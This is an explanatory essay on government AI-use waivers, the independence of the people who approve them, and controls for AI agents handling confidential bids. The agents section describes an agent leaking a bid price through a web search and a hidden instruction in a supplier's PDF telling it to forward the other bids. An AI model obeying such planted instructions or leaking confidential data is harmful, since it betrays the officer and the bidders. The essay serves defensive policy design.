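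Applicants made such requests on a short form. Customs and Border Protection's version, the *Waivers and Exceptions Request Form* (2010), required them to copy out the exact rule they wanted to be exempt from. The department's security chief then ticked "approved" or "disapproved" and gave a reason for any refusal.

The 2011 directive covered computer systems that could not meet a requirement, not individuals who wanted an app, and DHS may have replaced it since. But the procedure would be easy to adapt. It would have sent Gottumukkala's request to someone outside CISA, and the written reply would have answered most of Grassley's later questions. The step requiring the head of an agency to approve any waiver lasting more than a year would need to change, because an agency head who applied for one would be approving their own request.

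People who approve AI requests need protection, and they also need to be outside the applicant's chain of command. In January 2026, Gottumukkala tried to reassign Costello, whose office had handled his ChatGPT request, but other political appointees blocked the move at the time. No public evidence connects the attempt with the request or the uploads. Still, anyone in Costello's position would know that refusing the director could be risky. Pressure can also come from outside an agency. Two people told Reuters that DOGE staff had told DHS officials to use Musk's chatbot Grok, which the department had not approved. A DHS spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed any product.

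In a company, the equivalent of the department's security chief might be a parent company's security head or a member of the board's audit committee. Someone at that level should also approve the chief executive's requests. A small firm with nobody suitable could pay an outside adviser to review the few exceptions it grants.

DHS has moved towards looser waivers. Its revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects to the lack of independent review, public notice or an expiry date. His main concern is surveillance, and it is not clear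 whether the department would use this power to give one official access to a chatbot. If it did, the waiver could have fewer built-in limits than the one an agency needed in 2011 for an outdated computer system.

The Department of Energy also allows waivers for AI uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Its chief AI officer must report each waiver to the White House budget office, publish a redacted summary and review the waiver regularly. These safeguards are useful because an official who has to publish a waiver will think harder about whether it is defensible. The department is less strict about auditing, because the chief AI officer who grants the waivers is also responsible for auditing them.

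Written conditions also need technical controls to enforce them, especially for powerful users. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a DOGE team at the Treasury, where one employee sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval. The Treasury bureau involved had not set its security tools to detect and block such transfers. GAO concluded that the bureau was also poorly placed to hold the employee to its rules. The case did not involve a chatbot, but it suggests that DLP rules should still apply to anyone given an exception.

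### Rules for AI agents

All these rules depend on a person choosing what to upload. An AI agent may choose instead, which makes a rule such as "do not enter bidders' prices into a public tool" harder to obey.

In Interior's policy, McMaster distinguishes "work" modes, which connect a model to a user's email and files, from "web" modes, which send text from prompts over public networks. Staff may use sensitive data in work modes if the department has authorised and configured them, but never in web modes. The rule is clear enough for a chatbot that lets users switch between the two.

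An agent may combine the modes in one task. If the officer asks it to check whether the bids in a folder are reasonable, the agent could open a bid, find a price of $41,300 for a pump, and search the web for that pump and price. The search company would then have a confidential figure that the officer never typed or pasted. A rule for agents therefore has to cover the sequence of steps. The simplest rule would cut off the agent's web access once it has opened a sensitive file. A more permissive rule would allow searches that a filter had checked first, though such filters have limitations.

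An agent that works under the officer's login can normally open whatever the officer can, which may include personnel files and old disputes with suppliers. The employer should also limit the agent to the folder it needs for the task and remove that access afterwards. The agent could be allowed to read bids and draft a comparison freely, but need the officer's confirmation before it sends an email or shares a file. Confirmation also gives some protection against hidden instructions, such as an instruction in a supplier's PDF to forward the other bids. It works only if the officer reads each request, and people who see dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading.

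Freestone demands that someone be accountable for each agent, which is easier if the employer records the files the agent opened, the searches it made and the messages it sent. The Department of Energy warns that what staff enter into AI tools, and what the tools produce, may count as federal records that the public can request. With an agent, a record of the officer's single instruction would show almost nothing about what happened to the bids.

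Approval also has to be tied to a specific use. The Department of Energy requires new approval before an approved tool is put to a new high-impact use, and the same rule would suit agents that handle sensitive documents. Bowman similarly says that when DHS agencies share an AI model, the privacy analysis that justified it for one mission may not hold for the next. If an employer approves an agent to compare published bids, the agent should need another review before anyone connects it to the payments system.

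In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* that the US health department would study how employees use more advanced AI and what it would take to offer it across the department. Such a pilot could also produce the evidence that is missing for chatbots, if the department measures unapproved use before and after it.
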